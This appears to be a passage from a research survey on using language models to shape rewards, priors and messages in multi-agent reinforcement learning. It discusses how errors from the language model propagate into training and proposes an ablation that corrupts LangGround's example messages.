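In Guo and colleagues' method, LLM-MADDPG, humans screen a strategy before it becomes reward code. This timing is sensible because a strategy in words, such as "the nearest robot should block the exit", is easier to judge than a formula with six weights. Screening works best for faults that people can spot by reading. The Overcooked bonus for picking up a cooked soup looks reasonable, but its flaw became obvious only when trained chefs delivered hundreds of one-onion soups. Comparing teams trained on screened strategies with teams trained on the originals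 would show how much the screening helps.

A second language model can do some of the checking. In *QLLM* (2025), one model writes code that divides credit among agents and another evaluates it. On two StarCraft maps, teams trained with unchecked code did only slightly better than QMIX and much worse than those trained with the full method. However, the full method could generate several candidates and revise them, while the unchecked version had only one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

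Nourzad and Joe-Wong screen suggestions without a second model. They reject a suggestion if the language model gave its words low probabilities or if repeated answers disagree. Like repeated rankings, this removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not errors that the model repeats with high confidence.

### What training does with an error

The same mistake can fade away or become permanent, depending on where it enters the training.

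| Design | Effect of an error | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty toward a prior policy, as in LLM-aided MARL | Shifts the learned action for as long as training lasts | The shift is largest where the reward gives little guidance |
| Fading penalty or bonus, as in instructRL and *MIRA* | Loses its influence as the weight falls | The team may already have settled into a poor convention |
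| Potential-based reward | Cancels out over a whole run if the bonus has the exact form | Learning may be slower, or lead to a worse equilibrium |
| Reward program, as in Eureka and GARDEN | Becomes part of what the team is trying to achieve | More training makes the team better at the wrong thing |
| Message alignment, as in LangGround | Enters the messages, and perhaps behaviour through the shared hidden state | Fluent translations can mislead a person even if the team does well |

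A reward program needs the strictest checking, and it has to be checked against a measure of success separate from the reward. Mistakes matter less in a prior whose influence fades during training.

### Measuring the dependence directly

LangGround would suit a proper test because its examples are a fixed file that researchers can edit without asking GPT-4 for anything new. The learner, the task and λ would stay the same, and only the file would change, in three ways:

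- Deleting messages would leave gaps.
- Exchanging messages between unrelated situations would create random errors while keeping every sentence fluent.
- Renaming every cell by one fixed rule, such as swapping row and column, would create consistent errors.

Applying each change to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of situations gives 12 damaged files to compare with the original. Training on all 13 files with ten seeds each takes 130 runs. Li and colleagues needed four hours for a run at vision 0. At that rate, ten computers like theirs would finish in a little over two days.

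Deleting all the messages leaves a team trained on reward alone, which shows how much the text contributes. When smaller shares of the messages are changed, comparing a team whose messages were deleted with one whose messages were exchanged shows whether a false example is worse than none. If hallucinations don't affect performance, the two teams should finish equally fast.

Each team should also play with a partner that reads the translations. Swapping every row and column might not change a team's own speed but could send its new partner to the wrong cell. A test that measured only the trained agents would miss this.
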